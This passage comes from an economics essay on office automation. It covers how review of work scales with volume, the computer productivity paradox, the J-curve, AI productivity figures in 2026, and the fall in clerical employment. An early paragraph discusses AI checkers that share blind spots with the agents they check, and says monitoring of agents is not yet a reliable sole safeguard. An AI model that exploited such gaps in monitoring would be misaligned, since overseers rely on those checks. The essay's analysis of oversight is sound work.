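In Gan's formula, the checked share can stay high as volume grows only if machines do most of the checking. How much they can do varies greatly with the kind of work. Reid and colleagues point out that programs can test software automatically and that mistakes there show up quickly, whereas legal work needs a qualified person's assessment. Much office work involves both kinds of checking. Software can confirm that an invoice has the right total and matches the order and delivery note, but judging whether the firm should have bought the goods at all is harder to automate.

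Organizations don't always use the mechanical checks available to them. Gan estimates that about 52 percent of ICLR submissions make claims that someone could in principle check by rerunning code, while about 12 percent rest on mathematical proofs that a reader has to judge. Reviewers read both kinds of paper without rerunning the code. As submissions grew, review scores became worse at predicting which papers other researchers would cite, by about the same amount in both groups, though recent papers have had little time to collect citations. If the conference had rerun the code, the decline should have been smaller in the first group.

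AI models can check work that has no mechanical test, such as whether a letter answers the customer's question. If an agent makes mistakes in 5 percent of files and an AI checker catches 90 percent of them, only 0.5 percent of files go out with a mistake. But Catalini and colleagues warn that an agent and its checker may have the same blind spots. If the checker can't detect half of the agent's mistakes and catches 90 percent of the rest, 2.75 percent of files go out with a mistake. An office that assumed the two were independent would send out more than five times as many faulty files as it expected.

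Naito objects that an AI checker can also be wrong, so somebody has to verify the checker. The same is true of human reviewers, who recognized only 13 of 24 wrong answers in the Microsoft study. An office can measure a checker's reliability by having people carefully review a random sample of the files it approved. This takes a fixed number of hours and would also reveal shared blind spots, provided the people don't have them too.

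Automated monitoring of agents is now useful on live systems, but not reliable enough to be the only safeguard. Reid and colleagues add that some oversight techniques depend on features of current models that later models may lack. For now, machine checking is safest when it reduces the number of files people need to read and people still review the actions that could do the most harm.

Over longer periods, the growth of human checking depends on whether machines keep taking over more of it. Hiring the same number of new reviewers every year, like the one-off doubling that Naito considered, only delays when they fall behind a load that grows by a constant percentage. If volume grows by 30 percent a year, human time per file has to fall by 23 percent a year to keep total hours level. After ten years, the office would process almost 14 times as many files, and the clerk's average time per file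 would have fallen from four minutes to about 17 seconds. Nobody can properly review a file in 17 seconds, so people would read only a small fraction of the files, and machines would have to check the rest.

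## Whether the extra office work raised productivity

A clerk who reviews more files in an hour is more productive at reviewing, but the employer gains only if it can then sell more, or sell the same amount with fewer people. National statistics measure a firm's output by what it supplies to customers, so they do not count a memo that one department writes to another. An office that doubles its memos with the same staff has doubled its output per worker in the sense used so far, yet the productivity of the whole firm may not have changed. The New York firms that Attewell studied, where the volume of work grew almost as fast as output per worker, could have made large gains in individual tasks without selling anything more.

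### Solow's remark and Roach's figures

In the summer of 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The remark was offhand, but economists soon treated it as their leading puzzle and called it the productivity paradox, according to *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000). Businesses had invested heavily in computers, but productivity growth had slowed. Output per hour in the United States grew by 3.4 percent a year between 1948 and 1973 but only 1.2 percent a year between 1979 and 1997, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, in Issues in Science and Technology.

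Stephen Roach calculated that from the mid-1970s to 1986, output per production worker rose by 16.9 percent, while output per information worker fell by 6.6 percent. He concluded that the productivity shortfall lay in the part of the economy with the most white-collar workers and computers.

Brynjolfsson objected that output per information worker falls whenever firms employ more information workers for the same output, even if the firms become more efficient. This happened at the delivery firm that replaced two drivers with a clerk. If Roach divided the same output by both groups, his figures imply that there were about 25 percent more information workers for each production worker than a decade earlier (1.169 ÷ 0.934). That is a large shift towards office work, but it doesn't show that the additional office staff were unproductive.

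Studies of individual industries and firms were hardly more encouraging. Loveman examined 60 manufacturing businesses and estimated that computers had added roughly nothing to their output. Morrison and Berndt found that an extra dollar spent on information technology in manufacturing returned about 80 cents. By contrast, Bresnahan valued mainframes in finance at at least 1.5 to 2 times what firms had spent on them. But he inferred the value from how many computers firms bought as prices fell, which, as Attewell points out, assumes that the buyers knew what they were getting.

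### An effect too small to see

Brynjolfsson also showed that national figures could hardly have revealed the effect of computers, good or bad. In the early 1990s, American businesses owned computers and related equipment worth about 10 percent of a year's national output. Suppose this equipment earned a return of 20 percent a year, and that firms had taken 30 years to accumulate it. Then

10% × 20% = 2% of output

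2% ÷ 30 years ≈ 0.07 percentage points of growth a year

Brynjolfsson prints 0.06, but either figure would be too small to detect among the other things that affect growth. One office worker's equipment was worth about $10,000 and would add $2,000 a year to output, while the worker's salary and overheads came to around $100,000.

Productivity growth slowed by 2.2 percentage points, about thirty times this estimate. It was therefore unreasonable to expect computers to reverse the slowdown, or to blame it on money wasted on them.

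Wasted labour could have mattered more than wasted equipment, but it would still account for less than a tenth of the productivity slowdown. In 1991, the United States had roughly four million more managers than the growth of the workforce explains, or about 3 percent of all workers. If none of them had contributed anything, output per worker would have been about 3 percent lower than if they had all done useful work. Spread over the 17 years from 1974, that is 0.2 percentage points a year.

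Economists made the estimate for equipment more precise with growth accounting, which multiplies the growth rate of each input by the share of national income it earns. David cites Daniel Sichel's figures for 1987 to 1993. Computer hardware grew by about 17 percent a year and earned 0.9 percent of income, while software grew by 15 percent and earned 0.7 percent:

0.009 × 17 + 0.007 × 15 ≈ 0.26 percentage points a year

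This estimate is almost four times Brynjolfsson's, largely because it covers only years when the stock of computer capital was already large and still growing quickly. It also includes software and counts a faster computer as more capital.

But growth accounting can't show whether firms spent the money well. It assumes that computers earn a normal return, as other investments do. If half the computers had produced reports that nobody read, the method would still have counted all of them as adding to output.

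### Benefits that the statistics missed

In his review, Brynjolfsson considered four explanations for the missing productivity gains: the statistics mismeasured them, they took time to arrive, firms gained only at each other's expense, or managers used the technology badly. He thought mismeasurement might explain most of the shortfall.

The clearest case is banking, where government statisticians estimated output growth from employment growth, which made labour productivity constant by definition. A bank could have halved the time it took to process a loan without changing the official figures. Cash machines could make banks look less productive, because customers with easy access to cash wrote fewer cheques. Baily and Gordon revised several such practices and added 2.3 percent a year to productivity growth in finance, insurance and real estate between 1973 and 1987, or about 37 percent over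 the 14 years.

Differences between industries also suggest mismeasurement, though not conclusively. In manufacturing, where output is easier to count, output per hour in the industries that used computers most grew 2.8 percent a year before 1973 and 5.7 percent a year in 1990–1996. Growth in other manufacturing industries slowed from 3.1 to 2.6 percent. Outside manufacturing, heavy and light users both grew by less than 1 percent a year in the 1990s. Either computers did little for services or their benefits were not measured. Some of the manufacturing gain may also have come from computer makers, which used many computers themselves.

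Roach, by contrast, thought the official figures overstated productivity growth in services. In Issues in Science and Technology, he wrote that they assumed a 35-hour week and missed the work people did at home on laptops and mobile phones. In a Harris Poll, the median working week rose from 40.6 hours in 1973 to 50.8 in 1997. If service workers' hours had followed this trend, productivity growth in services would have been 0.8 percentage points a year lower than the official estimate, which was barely above zero. However, people may exaggerate their hours in polls. With hours from a government household survey, Roach's correction was only 0.2 points.

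Some of the extra office work may have been useful in ways that productivity statistics missed. Staff who kept track of thirty kinds of shirt, for example, gave customers a choice that the statistics hardly counted. Mismeasurement is a weaker defence of a monthly report for managers, because no customer receives it. If such a report is useful, it should eventually help the firm sell more or spend less, and statisticians can measure both of those more easily than convenience.

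### Winning customers from rivals

American Hospital Supply put ordering terminals in hospitals' purchasing departments and later gave the hospitals software to manage their stock. Ordering became easier and supplies arrived sooner. The company's sales and profits boomed, and business schools taught it as a model of how to use computers. But Attewell found that it had not become more efficient by his measures. Between 1974 and 1984, its gross profit, operating expenses and operating earnings, each as a percentage of sales, stayed the same or got worse.

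Suppose, for example, that a supplier sells $100 million of goods a year and spends $25 million on running the business. With the terminals, its sales double to $200 million and its expenses to $50 million. Its profit doubles too, although each dollar of sales still costs 25 cents to handle. If all the new orders came from rivals, hospitals are buying no more than before, and the terminals are an added expense.

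Attewell offers the company as an illustration rather than proof, and his ratios may understate productivity gains. They leave out any time the hospitals' purchasing clerks saved, and any efficiency gains the company passed on as lower prices, because revenue would then fall along with costs.

Marketing and market research can work in the same way. If one firm hires analysts to find out what its rivals' customers want, the others may have to do the same, and they can all end up with more office staff and the same market shares. Each firm would then lose customers without its analysts, so they are worth their salaries to it, but the economy as a whole gets little in return.

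Redistribution doesn't explain why researchers often found no benefit for individual companies. If computers mainly moved profits between companies, those that spent the most on them should have done visibly better than the rest. But Strassmann compared 38 service companies and found no relationship between spending on computers and return on investment.

### Computers in badly run offices

Strassmann's result would make sense if managers often bought computers that did not pay for themselves. Managers had as much trouble as researchers measuring what an office computer achieved. A department that saved time might have become less busy unless someone changed its targets or staffing. Roach believed that manufacturers had used computers better because foreign competition forced them to, while banks and insurers could get by with some inefficiency.

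Cron and Sobol studied 138 medical supply wholesalers and found that computers seemed to make no difference on average, but the heaviest users performed either very well or very badly. Computers may have helped well-organized firms and added to the confusion in the others. However, the two groups also differed in size and growth, which could have produced the same pattern.

If mismanagement is the right explanation, much of the extra office work was a waste even for the firm that paid for it, and better managers could have avoided it. Small samples make this hard to establish, as in Weill's study of valve makers.

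### Electric motors and the long wait

David compared the computer with the electric motor. Before electricity, factories had to place their machines near a waterwheel or steam engine, which drove them through shafts and rods. Electric power made this unnecessary, but the major gains in productivity came twenty years later, when companies built new factories and arranged the machines to suit the flow of work. An office that used a computer to print its old forms faster was like a factory that switched to electric power but left its machines where they were.

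David therefore expected the benefits of computers to arrive over decades, as firms developed new skills and new ways of organizing work. On this view, some of the extra office work was learning, as people tried out reports and procedures, kept those that helped and eventually dropped the rest. But David warned that firms would also put resources into "blind alleys" and that nothing guaranteed a recovery in productivity.

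Attewell doubted that office staff would ever finish learning to use their software. In the New York firms, the average computer application was three or four years old. Staff who had mastered one word processor had to start again on the next, often because a manager wanted everyone to use the same program. If he was right, learning would keep taking up staff time for as long as firms used computers.

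Roach objected to comparing computers with electricity. He argued that electricity improved the production of physical goods, while computers were supposed to improve thinking, which is much harder to speed up.

### The boom and the slowdown after it

Productivity growth soon rose sharply. American output per hour grew by nearly 3 percent a year from 1995 to 2004, according to Syverson (2026). In 2000 Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel used growth accounting to attribute about two thirds of the acceleration between the first and second halves of the 1990s to the use of information technology and the production of computers.

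In the 1980s, the computer industry produced less than 3 percent of the country's private output but accounted for a third of the growth in total factor productivity, which is output per unit of all inputs combined. Making better computers raised national productivity even if the offices that bought them became no more productive.

The best evidence that offices and other computer users became more productive comes from comparing firms over different lengths of time. Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt studied 527 large American firms between 1987 and 1994. Over one year, firms that added computers gained about as much output as expected from any investment of that size. Over five to seven years, the gains were up to five times larger. Brynjolfsson and Hitt thought this was because firms needed time to reorganize. Alternatively, firms with good prospects may have both bought more computers and grown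 faster for other reasons.

The boom supports the view that the gains from computers were partly delayed, but it does not show that all the reports and memos of the previous twenty years were useful. Firms may have become more productive partly by abandoning procedures they had introduced in the 1970s. Productivity growth also fell back to about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s, although offices had more computers than ever.

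### The productivity J-curve

Syverson, Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock later combined delay and mismeasurement in one explanation. To use a new technology well, firms have to train people and redesign their work. Accountants treat this as an ordinary expense, although, like a new building, it costs money now and is useful for years. Statisticians count the building as output but not the redesign.

Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each normally serve one unit of demand. Ten of them stop serving customers for a year to redesign the office around a new computer system.

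| | Serving customers | Redesigning the office | Units sold | Measured output per worker | Output per worker if the redesign counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| During | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| After | 100 | 0 | 110 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

Measured productivity first falls by 10 percent and then jumps by 22 percent, which looks roughly like a J on a graph. True productivity stays level at first and then rises by 10 percent. Part of that increase is a return on the year of redesign, but the statistics leave the redesign out of capital, so the whole increase appears as greater efficiency.

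The J-curve allows for much office work that is useful without producing anything a customer buys. But if the ten employees had spent the year on reports that nobody read, measured productivity would have fallen by the same 10 percent. The difference would appear only in the last row, where sales would fail to rise. Syverson writes that for earlier technologies, statistics may have understated productivity for well over a decade. During such a period, it is hard to tell whether an office is investing in its future or is simply unproductive.

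### AI and the productivity figures of 2026

Output per hour in American business outside farming rose 2.4 percent from the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

| Period | Annual growth in output per hour |
|---|---|
| 1947–2026 | 2.2% |
| 1995–2004 | nearly 3% |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |

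Productivity is therefore growing clearly faster than in the 2010s, but only at about its average pace since the Second World War. It grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter. The Bureau had first estimated 3.6 percent, and a revision that large makes a single quarter a poor guide to the trend.

AI probably did not start the recovery. Syverson dates it to mid-2022, before ChatGPT's release, when investment in AI was still small. More people had been changing jobs and starting businesses after the pandemic, which could also have raised productivity. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, likewise conclude that most of the recovery came before generative AI could have had much influence, and that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far.

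Economists disagree about whether AI has contributed to productivity growth since then. In February 2026 Brynjolfsson wrote that the gains were finally visible (Fortune, 2026). The government had just cut its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, and the same output from fewer workers means higher productivity. Torsten Slok saw no sign of AI in the figures for employment, productivity or inflation. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, Frey (2026) cites a San Francisco Fed measure that removes the effect of running people and machines harder. By that measure, productivity had grown by only 0.2 percent in a year.

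If AI were responsible, the industries that use it heavily should have improved most. Syverson found that they had, but the relationship was weak enough to be due to chance. Retail weakened it most, because its productivity accelerated although few retailers used AI. Leaving retail out more than doubles the correlation, but Syverson admits that dropping an inconvenient industry is risky. Çakır Melek and Miller (*A New U.S. Productivity Chapter*, 2026) also found faster growth in industries that used more AI, though AI use explained little of the national change. Most of the gains came from a few industries. The Kansas City Fed ranked industries by their contribution and found that the weaker ones, which together produce about 64 percent of the economy's output, had added nothing overall.

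Workers report larger time savings from AI than national figures support. In a quarterly survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming, which Poleg describes, employed adults estimate how much time generative AI saves them. According to The FRED Blog, the share of all American work hours saved rose from 1.6 to 2.2 percent over more than a year, starting in late 2024. If people had used all of that additional time to produce more, AI would have added roughly half a point a year to productivity growth, accounting for more than half of its improvement since the 2010s. The 11 hours a week that office workers claimed to save in Glean's survey would imply a far larger gain.

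People may overestimate how much time they save, or they may spend that time on polish and additional documents. Unrecorded work could also make productivity look higher than it is, as Roach suspected in the 1990s. Some employees at the company the Berkeley researchers observed sent prompts to an AI agent in the evening, and official statistics may miss those hours.

Senior managers notice less of an effect than workers do. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey of nearly 6,000 senior managers in four countries, which researchers at central banks and a university conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. AI was in use at 69 percent of the businesses, but about nine in ten of the managers said it had not affected their firm's productivity over the previous three years. They expected it to add 1.4 percent over the next three, or less than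 half a point a year.

The 734 American executives surveyed in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) were more positive. They reported gains, but *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026) notes that their firms' measured gains were smaller than the ones they perceived. Most firms had done little more than buy subscriptions, so not many of them can have gone far with the reorganization that is supposed to produce later gains if the J-curve applies to AI.

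The gains came mainly from new products and higher demand rather than lower costs. An abstract of *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* describes them as increases in revenue-based productivity, which compares a firm's revenue with its inputs. This measure rises when a firm makes something better, but it can also rise when the firm takes customers from a rival and spreads its fixed costs over more sales, or charges more for the same service. Researchers would need data on the firm's prices and its competitors to tell these causes apart. For administrative work, they would also need a measure of results that matter outside the office, such as claims correctly settled per employee.

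## Why clerical employment fell after 1980

An insurer can settle more claims per employee by settling more claims or by employing fewer people. After 1980, American firms needed fewer and fewer clerks for a given amount of business. Office support jobs fell from about 17 percent of employment in 1980 to just under 12 percent in 2019.

The number of clerks did not fall at first. Total employment grew by more than half over those years, so the shares imply about 17 million office support workers in 1980 and between 18 and 19 million in 2019. The heavy losses came late, from 2007 to 2013, when the United States lost almost two million clerical jobs and gained 387,000 managers, according to The Globe and Mail's *Clerks and Cashiers* (2013). The recession must explain part of the clerical loss, but probably not all of it, since the number of managers grew over the same period.

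### Entering data once

With early business computers, people often had to type the same data several times. A customer's typist typed an order, a clerk at the supplier typed it into the supplier's computer, and the customer's accounts clerk later typed the supplier's invoice into another computer. The amount of typing therefore grew with the number of orders.

That link weakened as offices stopped retyping information. Bar-code scanners and cash machines recorded each transaction as it happened, and networks sent the records between firms' computers. Customers began filling in forms on websites, and professionals typed their own documents.

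Some of the clerks' work vanished, while the rest moved to other people. Suppose an engineer needs a spare part:

| Step | Before networks | After |
|---|---|---|
| Typing the order | Typist, 5 minutes | Engineer, 6 minutes |
| Entering the order at the supplier | Clerk, 4 minutes | Nobody |
| Entering the invoice at the engineer's firm | Clerk, 4 minutes | Nobody |
| Finding out when the part will arrive | Clerk, 3 minutes | Engineer, 2 minutes |
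| Sorting out discrepancies (average) | Clerk, 2 minutes | Clerk, 2 minutes |

Clerical time per order falls from 18 minutes to two, so the number of orders would have to rise ninefold to keep the same clerks busy. But an engineer now spends eight minutes on each order, which brings the total to ten. If an engineer costs twice as much per minute as a clerk, each order costs as much in wages as before.

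The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects typists to lose work partly to software and partly to other employees who do their own typing, according to TechInformed. Data-entry clerks are losing work to AI, mobile devices that capture data and programs that read printed text. Nobody has measured how much of the total decline since 1980 came from work that disappeared and how much from work that moved to other people. The time customers spend on bank and airline websites is especially hard to trace because no employer records it.

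The remaining clerks also took on new work. Lumen Learning's *Computer Technology Increases the Demand for Some Workers* compares two editions of the government's career handbook. In 1976 the handbook described secretaries as people who relieved their employers of routine duties. By 2000, according to the handbook, their role had "greatly evolved", and they had taken on tasks that managers and professionals used to do.

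### The forecasts of the 1980s

Leontief and Duchin forecast that the economy would need 11 million fewer workers by 1990, and 20 million fewer by 2000, than it would have needed to produce the same output if automation had stopped in 1980. They did not expect total employment to fall, and they concluded that automation would not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000 if the economy managed a smooth transition. Job counts alone can't confirm or refute the two totals, because nobody can observe an economy that stopped automating in 1980.

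Their projections for particular occupations are easier to check. They expected clerical employment to fall by 1.4 percent between 1982 and 1995 while total employment grew by 34 percent, which would have cut the clerical share of employment from 16.8 to 12.4 percent.

Much of the decline that Leontief and Duchin expected came from word processors. They assumed that a typist with a word processor would produce five times as much, that 70 percent of typists would have one by 1990, and that offices would not permanently ask for more typing. Hunt and Hunt objected that the fivefold figure came from a trade magazine, while other studies that Leontief and Duchin cited had found labour savings of 20 to 50 percent. They also rejected the assumption that word processors would create no new work. If offices wanted two and a half times as much typing, even a fivefold gain would cut typists' hours by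 half rather than by 80 percent.

Hunt and Hunt expected clerical jobs to grow about as fast as other jobs or slightly more slowly, and routine back-office jobs to grow much more slowly than average. They based this partly on growth from 1972 to 1982, when the country added about four million clerical jobs. In their report to a federal employment commission, they attributed three million of these to general economic growth and 600,000 to the faster growth of industries with many clerks. At most 450,000 came from employers using more clerks relative to other staff. Finance had invested most heavily in office automation, and employers there were already using relatively fewer clerks, but the industry's growth added more than six times as many clerical jobs as this shift removed.

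| Group | Leontief and Duchin, 1982–1995 | Hunt and Hunt, next decade | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clerical workers | −1.4% | Average or slightly slower growth | About +11% in the 1980s, against +20% for all workers |
| Secretaries | −7% | Slow growth | Over 4 million in 1980, 3.5 million in 2004 |
| Bank tellers | −18% | Too uncertain to say | About 5% more in 2002 than in 1985 |
| Routine back-office clerks | −72% for office machine operators | Well below average growth | Typists fell from nearly a million around 1970 to 40,400 in 2025 |

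The counts come from different surveys, so small differences mean little. Hunt and Hunt predicted total clerical work in the 1980s more accurately than Leontief and Duchin, though it grew more slowly than they expected. Leontief and Duchin were right that the number of secretaries would fall and that the clerical share would drop to about 12 percent, but the share took about two decades longer to reach that level than they projected. Both pairs correctly identified routine work as the most vulnerable.

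Another forecaster, David Roessner, had predicted that voice input and artificial intelligence would sharply reduce clerical jobs in banking and insurance during the 1990s. Hunt and Hunt dismissed AI as "a technology which has been kicking around research labs since the 1950s" and thought nobody should base policy on predictions about it. They were right about the 1990s. They also warned that forecasts more than about ten years ahead were not worth much, and this applies to their own forecasts too.

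### Eight million job advertisements

Employment totals don't show how the remaining clerical jobs changed. Dillender and Forsythe (2022), in *Computerization of White Collar Jobs*, studied this with 8 million online advertisements for office support jobs, posted in 2007 and from 2010 to 2016. They sorted the software mentioned in each advertisement into 69 categories, counting both Excel and Quattro Pro, for example, as spreadsheets. They could then follow an employer within one area and see what else changed when it began asking for new software.

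Employers who adopted new software asked for more education, with a large increase in the year of adoption and the two years after it. Their job advertisements also described a wider range of tasks, including some from higher-skilled office jobs. Demand for traditional tasks did not fall, according to NBER's summary. An employer who once hired someone to type and file might now want a graduate who could also analyse the accounts.

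Dillender and Forsythe then compared local labour markets. Because local software adoption might reflect a booming economy, they used national adoption patterns to predict how much each area would adopt. Office support employment was about one percentage point lower where office software use was one standard deviation higher. College graduates in these jobs, mainly women, earned over 3 percent more. Total employment rose, but most of the additional jobs went to college-educated women, and wages in other occupations fell. A filing clerk without a degree could therefore be worse off even in an area that gained jobs.

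The link between software and education requirements is less certain than the size of the sample suggests. Employers had begun asking for more education before they adopted the software, so both changes may have been part of a reorganization already under way. Advertisements also record what employers want, which may differ from whom they hire. After the 2008 recession, many employers could be choosy whatever software they used. The local comparison is better evidence that software reduced clerical jobs, but it covers only the last part of the decline.

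### Bank tellers and cash machines

Bank tellers are a popular example of workers who survived automation. Cash machines took over some of their most common tasks, but the number of tellers did not fall while banks were installing the machines (Bessen 2015, *Toil and Technology*).

| Year | Cash machines | Tellers |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 60,000 | 500,000 |
| 2002 | 352,000 | 527,000 |
| 2018 | about 500,000 | 472,000 |
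| 2025 | – | 339,200 |

The figures for 1985 and 2002 come from Econlife (2015), and those for 2018 come from Brookings, a research institute. The latest count comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job declines*.

The machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Creators' *What Bank ATMs Teach Us About AI* cites Bessen's finding that an average urban branch went from about 20 tellers to 13, while the number of urban branches grew by 43 percent. If branches are the volume and branches per teller the productivity, the earlier rule, v ÷ g, gives

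1.43 ÷ (20 ÷ 13) = 0.93

Urban bank branches needed about 7 percent fewer tellers in total, but would have needed 35 percent fewer if banks had not opened new branches. The national total held up slightly better, perhaps because of branches elsewhere. Cash machines probably didn't lead to every new branch, since states and Congress were also removing limits on where banks could open them. Tellers' work changed too, as banks wanted them to sell financial products as well as count cash.

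Schickling (2026), chief economist at the investment firm Vanguard, used this history to question the idea that AI will eliminate jobs for good. David Oks, who thinks people underestimate the demand for professional work, nevertheless calls the cash machine story "only the first half". In an essay that (Roughly) Daily quotes, he blames the iPhone for the second half. Cash machines made each branch cheaper to run, but customers who pay bills and deposit cheques by phone may not need a branch at all.

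The number of bank branches grew for almost half a century (Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan, *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches*, 2025) before peaking in 2010 (LSU, *The Case of the Disappearing Bank Branches*, 2025). The number of tellers fell by 28 percent between 2018 and 2025.

Online banking eliminated many teller jobs partly because customers found it convenient and partly because it made branches less profitable. It could do this without doing a teller's work better. A branch earns much of its profit from depositors who accept low interest, and people who bank online can easily move their money to a better account. *The Decline of Bank Branching*, by Narayanan and colleagues, examines branch openings and closings from 2001 to 2023. Both were more common in areas where depositors responded strongly to interest rates, and established banks kept their branches where customers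 were less likely to leave. The pandemic then sped up closures by pushing more people to bank online.

### Bookkeepers and accountants

Accounting software divided two occupations that work with the same figures. Bookkeeping clerks record transactions and check that the records agree. Accountants decide how to treat unusual transactions, prepare and audit financial statements, and advise on taxes.

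The United States had about 1.8 million bookkeepers in 1980 and 1.53 million bookkeeping clerks in 2025. Total employment grew by roughly 70 percent over that period, so if bookkeeping had kept its share there would now be about three million. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects another 85,600 of these jobs to disappear by 2035, the fifth-largest loss of any occupation. Accountants are not among the 30 occupations with the largest expected losses, the smallest of which is 13,200 jobs, so any loss the Bureau expects for accountants is smaller than that.

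Suppose a bookkeeper spends two minutes on each of a company's 5,000 monthly transactions, or 167 hours a month. Software then records 95 percent of them automatically. The bookkeeper spends six minutes on each of the other 250, which takes 25 hours. If the number of transactions triples, the bookkeeper still needs only 75 hours. The accountant's workload depends much less on the number of transactions. A company that has tripled in size may also have opened a foreign office or bought a rival, which would give the accountant more work.

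Job titles can exaggerate this contrast. The sociologist Michael Handel, writing for the Bureau of Labor Statistics in 2022, noted that software might replace accountants who mainly prepare tax returns without affecting other accountants' work. An accountant who spends most of the day on standard returns is in much the same position as a bookkeeper.

### Can an AI agent do without a clerk?

Earlier software replaced clerks where information already came in a fixed format, such as a bar code or a web form. When a customer wrote that a parcel had arrived broken, a computer could store the complaint and issue a refund, but somebody had to read the letter, find the order, decide what the customer should get and write back. An AI agent can do all four tasks. If it needs no help, the number of letters can grow without adding clerical hours, as happened with orders that no longer needed retyping.

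The best reason to think AI agents resemble the later phase of office computing more than the earlier one is that they can both enter data and act on the results. The first computers left those tasks to clerks. Agents may also spread faster than networks did, because an agent can read a supplier's letter even if the supplier hasn't changed its own system.

The opposing argument is that people will still be needed for the cases software can't handle. In the 2015 paper *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, the economist David Autor argued that computers replace people in routine tasks but make judgment and problem-solving more valuable. He wrote that the obstacles to automating tasks that require judgment and common sense "remain immense". AI has since overcome many of those obstacles, so the argument now depends more on how often agents fail than on whether they can do such tasks at all.

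In the bookkeeping example, an agent might resolve 200 of the 250 exceptions. The remaining 50 would probably be the hardest, and if each took 15 minutes, the bookkeeper would need 12.5 hours. The agent would have resolved 80 percent of the exceptions but saved only half the time spent on them. The remaining 12.5 hours is still a small fraction of the original 167.

Responsibility is another reason to keep people. A customer who loses a claim may want to appeal to a person, and a court may want to know who approved a payment. But this protects clerks less than it protects professionals. The person who signs the accounts is usually an accountant or a director, so a firm can keep someone responsible without keeping the clerk who prepared the figures. The number of responsible people a firm needs depends partly on how much of the agents' work they review.

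Jobs that involve dealing with customers may last longer partly because people value human contact, which is why Hunt and Hunt expected them to do well. Tellers kept their jobs for years while customers still came to the counter, but customers cared less about dealing with a person once using a phone was more convenient. The same could happen to receptionists and customer service staff if customers find AI agents quicker to deal with.

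### Office jobs in 2025 and 2026

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) forecasts that office and administrative support will lose 752,100 jobs between 2025 and 2035, more than any other major occupational group. That is 4 percent of its jobs, which implies the group had about 18.8 million jobs in 2025, or 11 percent of all jobs.

| Occupation | Jobs in 2025 (thousands) | Projected for 2035 (thousands) | Change |
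|---|---|---|---|
| All occupations | 170,281 | 176,199 | +3.5% |
| Customer service representatives | 2,666 | 2,524 | −5.3% |
| General office clerks | 2,600 | 2,444 | −6.0% |
| Secretaries, except legal, medical and executive | 1,890 | 1,776 | −6.0% |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 948 | 932 | −1.7% |
| Bank tellers | 339 | 295 | −13.2% |
| Data-entry clerks | 132 | 98 | −25.5% |
| Typists | 40 | 27 | −34.4% |

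These projections are weak evidence that AI's effect will be small. The Bureau assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace, and warns that its methods probably won't give reasonable results if progress is much faster. It also adjusts for new technologies only when the evidence is convincing. *A grim job outlook meets a scrappy workforce* (Savage, 2026) reports that the number of secretaries and administrative assistants fell from about 3.5 million in 2004 to 2.1 million in 2024, about 2.5 percent a year. The Bureau's forecast for a slightly narrower category reflects its caution, with a decline of only about 0.6 percent a year over the next decade.

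Most of the decline in secretarial jobs happened before ChatGPT existed, so a falling number of secretaries is not in itself evidence of AI's influence. Handel found no general acceleration of job losses in occupations that people cited as vulnerable to AI, and noted that older technologies such as office software and self-service might still be having an effect. To attribute losses to AI, researchers would need to show that clerical jobs are disappearing faster than they would have without it.

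Individual accounts suggest that AI saves a lot of time on some tasks. Deanna Danger, an executive assistant at Vanderbilt University, told Savage that AI tools now take her meeting notes and that work that used to take hours now takes less than five minutes. She still has her job and says she can now take part in the meetings. But if other assistants save as much time, a university may decide that one assistant can support two executives.

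White-collar employment as a whole has been weak recently. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that found about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The figures do not show how many of the missing jobs were clerical. Higher interest rates and overhiring during the pandemic may each explain part of the gap.

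The report's figures on entry-level jobs are more direct evidence of AI's effect. In the year to June 2026, the share of job advertisements for entry-level positions was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but hardly changed in the economy as a whole. Some of these industries may have hired unusually many beginners in 2021 and 2022, which would make a later drop look larger.

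The researchers say that employers are reducing their workforce by hiring fewer people rather than by laying workers off. Offices that installed computers in the 1950s also cut jobs mainly by transferring staff and not replacing those who left. A low number of layoffs is therefore weak evidence that employers need as many clerks as they did before AI.
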